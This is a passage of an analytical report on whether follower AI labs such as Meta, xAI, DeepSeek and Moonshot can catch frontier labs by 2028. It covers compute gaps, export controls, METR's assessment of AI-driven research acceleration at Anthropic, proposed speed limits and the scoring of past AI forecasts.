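Meta got close to the frontier, fell back and got close again. It trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over six times as much as Moonshot later used for Kimi K2.5. By Epoch AI's statistical test, the model was level with the best closed model of July 2024. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, for a closed model.

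Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages worth over $100 million. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the company's "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months before October 2026, or August 2025.

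Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the division's first model on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Three updates followed in five months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that on 2 September only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the index than the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3. Neither had been on the index in mid-July, so by this measure Meta was less than seven weeks behind. But only Meta's partners could use that version at the time.

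The result looked worse on the rebuilt index. In November Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) scored Muse Wonder, a newer and larger model than Muse Spark, at 44, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 14 below Opus 5.5. A bigger version, Muse Wonder Full, led all models on one test of professional documents but scored no more than 50 overall. Meta trained both at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. After 14 months and with a very large cluster, Meta was roughly level with Moonshot.

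Meta presents some evidence that larger models still have an advantage that ordinary benchmarks miss. It tested Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort, comparing each model's scores on the kinds of task it had been trained for with its scores on other kinds. Both models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they reasoned for longer, but at the same score on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. Meta chose the tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a follower that matches a leader's scores with a smaller model will do worse on work that neither developer anticipated, which may include breaking into an unknown network.

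The second attempt also produced a good cheap model. Muse Ember scores 36 on the rebuilt index, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task. It is weak on factual knowledge. On one test it answers 21% of questions correctly, compared with 35% for Haiku 5.5, partly because it declines to answer most of them.

### The labs that slipped or never arrived

Labs have found it easier to get close to the frontier than to stay close. DeepSeek was about four months behind with R1 and about eight months behind with V4 Pro. In October, its V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the rebuilt index, below Claude Haiku 5.5, though this may understate what DeepSeek can do because Flash is its smaller line. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also scored 32.

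Both labs still matter commercially. Cloutier and colleagues wrote on 21 August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. GLM-5.3, which came within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, was therefore available at most four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, not six months after, as the date of Epoch AI's comparison suggests.

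Inflection had money, experienced founders and plans for one of the largest clusters of its day. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said averaged over 94% of GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was then a year old. Within two weeks Microsoft had hired two of the founders and most of the staff. Inflection had made respectable technical progress, but it had no business that could pay for a more expensive successor.

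Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence with the stated plan of releasing no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, so the absence of a public model is little evidence of what it has built. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which began by selling a service for customising other developers' open models. Both companies attracted well-known researchers and billions of dollars within a year or so of starting, but neither has shown outsiders that these were enough to reach the frontier.

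Amazon designs its own AI chips and runs the largest cloud business in the world, yet it took more than three years to release a model within six months of the frontier, and that model met the threshold by about a week. Amazon had meanwhile invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which may have been a better use of money than developing its own models.

### What money bought

xAI and Meta's second team had the money to buy chips quickly, and each got near the frontier in less than two years, which would have been very hard without a large cluster. Money also let labs recover from setbacks. Meta could write off Llama 4 and start again, and xAI can afford for Grok 5 to be most of a year late. A smaller lab might not survive losing a year.

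Beyond some minimum, though, spending is a poor predictor of how fast a lab gets close to the frontier. DeepSeek took 18 months with a hedge fund's money, while Amazon took about 40. The slower labs probably had different problems. xAI's were in networks and software, Amazon had little public record of training frontier models, and Meta had plenty of researchers in 2025 but had to reorganise them.

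Well-funded labs also did not reliably use compute efficiently. Grok 4 used several times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. By the formula in the scaling section, a lab that is one-seventh as compute-efficient as the leader would need seven times the leader's compute just to match it.

Musk's company has not taken the lead with the hardware it bought, and Anthropic, a rival it is trying to catch, now trains and runs models on some of it. According to 凤凰网, filings with the American securities regulator show that SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, which would be close to half of the chips that Heffernan counts at Memphis in September. Anthropic pays for the chips but did not have to wait for anyone to build the data centre.

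### The compute gap

Unlike xAI, Chinese labs appear to use their chips well but have few of them. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so Anthropic's training runs weren't necessarily all ten times as large.

AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI. A lab with a smaller budget could therefore hide the gap for a while by running fewer experiments. In an invented example, a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for its final training run and 80 for experiments. A follower with 10 units that divides them the same way has only two for its final run, a tenth of the leader's. If it could learn everything it needed from others and skip the experiments, it could put all 10 into the run, and the leader's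 run would be only twice as large. But MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that followers can't skip them.

A follower that cuts its experiments also gives up discoveries of its own. It will tend to learn what works only when a leader releases something, and so stay at least one training run behind.

#### How long data centres take

A lab with money but no chips must also wait for a building, electricity and deliveries. xAI built its first cluster in 122 days, which was exceptional, and the network problems that Constantin describes suggest that building so quickly had drawbacks. Meta announced in July 2025 that Prometheus would start up in 2026, and released the first models it trained there in October 2026, 15 months after the announcement.

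These delays use up much of the two years. If a lab takes 18 months to build a data centre and four to train a model, it has two months left for everything else. A lab that waits for a leader to demonstrate a capability before ordering hardware will therefore probably miss the deadline. A follower that was already building may meet it comfortably, and most large technology companies are in this position.

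Labs can avoid the wait by renting chips. Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2 lists Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection, another American start-up, as users alongside SpaceXAI. A lab with money and no legal obstacle can do the same if anyone has chips to spare.

#### What export controls do

Chinese labs do face a legal obstacle. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and, with its allies, also restricts sales of chipmaking machines. Chinese factories can't get the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits, and they struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. In its policy paper on 2028, Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

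Huawei's percentage can fall even if its output doesn't. If Nvidia doubles its production and Huawei's stays flat, Huawei's share drops from 4% to 2%. The figures also omit other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. They help show how much China can make, but they are a poor guide to how much its labs can use.

Chinese labs can use a good many more chips than China makes. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Smuggling is another route, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to American officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained a recent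 model on banned chips.

The controls on American chips seem to hurt Chinese labs. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and says leading Chinese labs name a compute shortage as a chief constraint. Anthropic wants tighter controls and would benefit from them, but these complaints come from the labs' own executives, who have little reason to exaggerate their weakness to investors.

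### Whether the gap will widen by 2028

One argument that the gap between American and Chinese labs will widen is that American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, some of which will hold millions of chips. Chinese labs have neither the chips nor comparable revenue. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's whole AI sector if Washington also closed the loopholes in its export controls. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China would not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

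More compute also lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, which make its compute more productive. Tang Jie, of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. scaling01 argues that the small lags of July 2026 may be misleading, because Chinese labs might have caught up with one generation of models just as the leaders moved to the next. Mythos was rumoured to have ten trillion parameters, and OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX were rumoured to be working on models of the same size. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 did open a clear lead on the harder tests that autumn.

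However, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026, after several years of export controls. The gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. Chinese labs can keep renting and smuggling chips, the US government may loosen the controls, and China's latest five-year plan shows signs of a bigger push for compute. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028, so even the company that argues hardest for a long American lead treats that lead as dependent on policy. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about the years after that.

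A wider compute gap would delay followers by less than its size suggests, provided they can keep adding compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year and the leader's advantage in effective compute doubles from tenfold to 20-fold. A follower with fixed compute would need 33 months to catch up instead of 25. One that also triples its compute every year would need 16 months instead of 13. Such a follower would overcome even a 50-fold advantage, Nvidia's forecast lead over Huawei in 2027, in 21 months.

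A hard limit on Chinese labs' compute growth would therefore threaten the catch-up claim more than the size of the leaders' budgets does. If Chinese labs had to rely on domestic chips and the output of those chips stayed flat, they would wait as long as the follower with fixed compute, which in most cases is more than two years. Kimi K3's size suggests that at least one Chinese lab was still far from that limit in mid-2026. The limit doesn't apply to Meta, Amazon or xAI, which can buy chips freely.

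### The success rate

Seven of the eleven attempts came within about six months of the frontier at some point. Only four are known to have done so within two years of starting or restarting: xAI's, DeepSeek's and both of Meta's. That is four out of ten, leaving out Thinking Machines, whose two years are not over.

This rate is for a harder task than the one in the catch-up claim. A new lab has two years from the day it opens to hire a team, find chips and get close to a frontier that keeps moving. In the catch-up claim, the target is fixed and most followers already exist when the two years start.

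GPT-4 is a fairer test because it came out in March 2023, so the two-year window for matching it has closed. Eight labs in the table existed then or started soon after. By March 2025, seven of them (xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta, Mistral and Amazon) had published models that beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests, and only Inflection had not. The companies reported some of those results themselves, but several of the models beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. Mistral and Amazon both passed this fixed level, although they appear to lag when compared with the current frontier.

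These numbers are very small. If the labs were a random sample, four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and seven in eight with 47% to nearly 100%. But they are not a random sample, because the labs learned from the same papers and the same leaders' products. One success therefore made the next more likely, and all seven successful labs matched the same model. The list also omits Apple, Microsoft, ByteDance, Cohere and many start-ups that raised hundreds of millions of dollars and never came close to the frontier. Including more of those would lower the first rate considerably.

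GPT-4 may also have been unusually easy to match. OpenAI sold access to it from the start, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and training a competitive model cost much less in 2024 than it does now. Most labs that can keep paying for frontier-scale training will probably match a given level within two years, but a typical start-up with one or two billion dollars may well not.

None of the attempts in the table achieved lasting parity. xAI led for about a month in 2025, but in late 2026 no follower matched Anthropic and OpenAI across a broad set of tests. There have been too few attempts to rule out a modest chance of success. If one attempt in five succeeded on average, ten attempts would all fail about one time in nine.

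## Whether the leading labs are pulling away

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to help build the next ones. If that help speeds up their research more than it speeds up their rivals', their lead will grow, even over followers with plenty of chips. There is fairly good evidence that the leaders' progress has accelerated, though much of it comes from the leaders themselves. The evidence that followers have failed to keep up is much weaker.

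### Two labs that sped up at different times

Progress at the frontier had already accelerated once, around the time reasoning models arrived and before AI could do much research. Besides the near-doubling of the ECI's growth rate from April 2024, Epoch AI finds that growth in the length of tasks models can complete sped up by 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI sells no models, so it had less at stake in this result than the labs have in theirs.

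nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread on LessWrong, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Epoch AI's scores fit this. OpenAI gained 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 21.7 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and about 13 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's progress accelerated only in late 2025, again by roughly a factor of two.

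OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each doubled their pace once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. This is the more hopeful explanation for labs that are behind, because they can presumably adopt a method that took a year or so to spread from one leader to another, but they can't use a rival's private model.

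### Anthropic's trend around Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how much the apparent acceleration in April 2026 depended on where Anthropic split the data. With the split at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the split at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

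The higher figure depends on very little data. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later than it did, with the same score, the slope between the two models would have been half as steep. Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview by nine days, scored in line with the old trend.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, in which mathematics matters more at the top end. Coding and agent tasks may better indicate whether AI can speed up AI research, but Anthropic also sells AI to do them.

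After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, but said it couldn't publish the details. It had a commercial reason to present the model as a large advance, but also a reason to play down AI's role, because using AI to double the rate of progress would cross a threshold in its safety policy.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said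 it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's index, and the result varies with the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make that harder to believe and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper slope also fits well.

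| Analysis of Anthropic's index | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus a steeper slope | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

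Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. So nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right.

#### How close this comes to automated research

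If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold, just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic uses as its threshold for automated research. A small, disputed difference in the estimate could therefore make the arrival claim true long before any model replaces Anthropic's researchers.

How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research is already in dispute. In a public document in August, the company said that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's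 mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and judged that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had probably been crossed.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI learns most easily. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

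Other signs of acceleration should be discounted heavily. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that each line is as useful as before, but some colleagues disagree. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview in an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

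#### Who had an interest in the result

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the researchers in as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome a finding that a company is accelerating, but regulators may take it as a reason to intervene.

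Anthropic also decided what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers," so readers can't check the strongest part of the case. But the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals don't, an advantage that money alone won't remove.

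### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 models, which Pachocki published in November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

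How soon those capabilities might arrive depends on which trend continues. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, reaching those levels would take 2.7 and 3.6 years. Even if we knew when loss would reach 0.70, we wouldn't know what a model could do at that level. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

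The acceleration is sevenfold partly because progress was slow in the years before it. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose releases Epoch AI dates a year apart, then barely changed until GPT-5.2. The 2026 pace is only about twice the pace of that earlier drop. gw's explanation is that OpenAI applied two years of research at once, which matches how OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026. If this is right, OpenAI may be unable to repeat the jump until it has accumulated more unused ideas. But Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that AI will help produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

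Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that two broader measures, the ECI and METR's own index, show no similar break from trend. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output. A model that gains a lot from writing a longer answer could do better on tests than expected from its loss, so loss and test scores needn't accelerate together.

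OpenAI accepted some competitive disadvantage by publishing, since its rivals now have a clearer picture of its progress. In return, it wanted other labs to adopt limits expressed in the same measure. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. These records can show how fast each company is improving, but not which one is ahead, because labs divide text into tokens differently and test on different samples. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI therefore can't be compared directly with 0.76 elsewhere.

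### How a lead could grow

A leading lab can use a new model for research as soon as training ends. The model writes code, runs experiments and helps build its successor while followers work with older tools. By the time the lab releases the model, it may have a better one in private. Anthropic's staff used an early Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could buy a model of that class. If a private model doubled the leader's research pace for 15 weeks while a follower's pace stayed the same, the leader would gain an extra 15 weeks of progress at the old rate, and it could then do the same with the next model.

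Even a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. If a follower stays six months behind the leader while both speed up from 15 ECI points a year to 30, the gap grows from 7.5 points to 15. By Epoch AI's rough rule for converting points into task length, the leader's advantage in task length grows from 2.8-fold to eightfold.

Now suppose that the leader doubles its pace and the follower doesn't.

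| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap in points | Months since the leader was at the follower's level | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 22.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 18 | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 37.5 | 15 | 30 |

The usual backward-looking lag stays the same for the first six months, even though the gap doubles, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Stable lags are therefore weak evidence about whether the leader has sped up very recently. The follower would still match the leader's starting capabilities within six months, but it would miss the two-year deadline for any capability that the leader first reached after month 18.

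#### Why followers may keep up

Real followers don't stand still in this way, because they can use released models for their own research as well as for distillation. Moonshot can also use Kimi K3.1 Pro. Followers lack the newest model for a few months, and may lack the compute to use it as heavily. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do, but that compares the companies with ordinary users, not with well-funded labs.

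The need for experiments also limits how much a better research assistant can speed up progress. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, that estimate implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress only 1.3-fold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a fourfold gain would speed it up about 1.75-fold, which implies a power of about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. A smaller power means that a follower is held back less by lacking the leader's private model and more by lacking chips.

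METR's later estimate of AI's contribution is closer to Greenblatt's figure, though Anthropic's models had improved by then. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much weight compute received.

The best evidence against a growing lead is that followers have stayed close for longer than they could have in the example. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025. A follower that was six months behind then and never sped up would be ten months behind by December 2026. But Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had broadly held since July. The best followers have evidently sped up too, at least on those tests. They could still fall back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI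 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could help put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. That lag would be a real setback, but still much shorter than two years.

### Withheld models and a slower frontier

Most of these lags compare released models, so they leave out the time each lab uses a model before release. The lag between the labs' best private models is the public lag, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. If the leader had used a matching model privately for 105 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos-class models, and Moonshot had used its own for 30, the private lag would be 139 days, or about four and a half months.

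Counting withheld models therefore usually lengthens the lag, though not always by much. dprkay compared two of the unreleased models in METR's data with public models from the same dates and found differences of 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. But if leaders start to hold models back for longer, the lag between public models will shrink even though followers are no closer to the leaders' best models.

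A deliberate slowdown by the leaders would shorten the lag by letting followers actually catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human direction.

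Suppose a leader gaining 30 points a year slows to 15, while a follower six months behind keeps gaining 30. The follower closes the 15-point gap in a year. Here too, the backward-looking lag stays at six months for the first six months, then falls to zero over the next six. A limit that bound every American lab could let Meta, Amazon and xAI catch up in the same way, until they reached the limit themselves. An agreement on such a limit may be the most plausible route to parity by 2028.

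However, followers might also slow down if leaders released fewer advances, because they would have less to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think the current lag is the wrong guide to what would happen in a slowdown. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place and says the United States could pace development without losing its lead.

A limit on pretraining loss alone might also do little to slow the leaders. Lorica notes that labs could get around it by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, or by using the waiting time to find better training methods. A leader that found better methods might jump ahead as soon as the limit rose.

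When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it wasn't a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A company near the front could also gain from rules that restrain its closest rivals. The speed limits remain a proposal, but if they gained the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, they could delay automated research until after April 2028 and make it easier for followers to match what already exists.

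## How well short-range forecasts have done

The arrival claim and the catch-up claim are both forecasts about the next two years. People have made many AI forecasts roughly two years ahead, and enough of them can now be checked to show which kinds were wrong and in which direction.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a rule for deciding whether it came true, and a probability. "China will have its own Mythos before long" has none of these. A version anyone could score would be "By 7 April 2027, Britain's AI Security Institute will report that a Chinese model finished The Last Ones in at least three of ten attempts", with a probability such as 80%.

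The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters give that statement 80% and 25%, and it comes true, they score:

(0.80 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.25 − 1)² = 0.56

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have scored better by doing the same.

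Over many questions, forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. But on a single question, exaggerating often improves the score. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 95% will beat one who says 80% four times in five. It takes many questions to tell the two forecasters apart, and most people who forecast AI in public have only a handful of forecasts that have been resolved.

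Executives rarely give a timeframe, a test and a probability together. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei, speaking at an Anthropic event for the financial industry on 5 May 2026, "would guess" that other AI labs were one to three months behind and that Chinese models were "maybe" six to 12. The reported remark includes no test and no probability. If the second range was right, his Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.04 if he was 80% sure and 0.25 if he was 50% sure.

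Two graders can also reach opposite verdicts on nearly the same claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AIs working "more like employees" in the same year. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates that passage fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible, because Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, while general-purpose assistants struggled to find users.

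### Forecasts about catching up

Two forecasts from the spring of 2023 were nearly opposite. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. In an internal memo leaked a month later, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", and that hobbyists with about $100 were doing things Google struggled to do with $10 million.

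Neither forecast describes late 2026 well. Followers matched Anthropic's best model of late 2025 within about half a year, so Anthropic was wrong if it meant that nobody could reach a leader's old level. If it meant that nobody could catch up with leaders who kept improving, it has been right so far, though the period it was forecasting has barely begun. The memo was right that open models would stay close, but the closest ones came from companies that can afford very large training runs, not from the $100 projects that had worried its author.

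Forecasts about China were often too dismissive. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong post, collects several. One forum user wrote that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building human-level AI. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said around 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that this had been accurate at the time, and compared the criticism to blaming someone for the 2008 recession because they had said in 2006 that there was no recession.

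Other replies show how hard such statements are to score. One commenter argued that the real predictions, that China lacked computing power and that its government valued stability, still held, and that everyone had expected China to follow fast. Another would count China as "racing" only if it did something dramatic, such as concentrating its chips in a state-backed project. The post's author thought Chinese labs had plainly caught up, whatever anyone called it. In this report's terms, the dismissive forecasts were wrong about catch-up but have not yet been proved wrong about parity.

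Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar mistake in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades that prediction as clearly wrong. Of the essay's other major predictions, it grades three as on track, two as open and two as too early to call.

*AI 2027* also underestimated how close the leading company's rivals were. It put them three to nine months behind in late 2025, but its authors now think the top American companies were within two months of one another. A reader objected that they hadn't said which company was ahead.

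In 2025, the annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard within a year. It counted this as correct because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web-development board in July 2026, though it acknowledges that this was a lead on only one kind of task. The prediction was also easier to meet because any major leaderboard would count. With an independent 10% chance of topping each of ten leaderboards, the chance of topping at least one is 65%. Rankings on real leaderboards tend to move together, so the chance would be lower than that, but still above 10%.

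In the spring of 2026, guesses about how long other models would take to catch up with Mythos varied widely, and Amodei's were among the shorter ones. *5 Takes on Mythos*, a newsletter post, said that open-weight models usually caught up after a few months but called one to two years more realistic for Mythos. In June, Dborin extrapolated the trend in open-weight models' lag on a general index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026.

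| Made | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic: nobody will catch the leaders of 2025–26 | Followers are months behind but not level | Wrong so far on catch-up, right so far on parity |
| 2023 | Google memo: no moat against open models | Open models stayed within months, mostly thanks to well-funded labs | Half right |
| About 2023 | Leahy: no appreciable risk from non-Western countries | DeepSeek was about four months behind in January 2025 | Wrong, if read as a forecast |
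| 2024 | *Situational Awareness*: open models will fade | They stayed close | Wrong |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: rivals three to nine months behind in late 2025 | Zero to two months, by its authors' estimate | Too slow |
| 2025 | State of AI Report: a Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | Kimi K3 led one board | Right, narrowly |
| Spring 2026 | *5 Takes on Mythos*: open-weight models need one to two years | About six and a half months on simulated networks | Too slow on that test |
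| May 2026 | Amodei: other labs one to three months behind | GPT-5.5 was already close | Right or slightly slow for OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Amodei: Chinese models six to 12 months behind | About six and a half months on simulated networks | Right on that test |
| June 2026 | Dborin's trend line: no lag on 3 December | 93 days on a related index | Too fast |

Five of these ten forecasts underestimated followers in at least one respect, and only the memo and the trend line clearly overestimated them. The proportion means little because people remember bold forecasts, so the list isn't a random sample. Still, the list is evidence against the idea that predictions of fast catch-up are mostly hype.

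#### How the starting date changes the result

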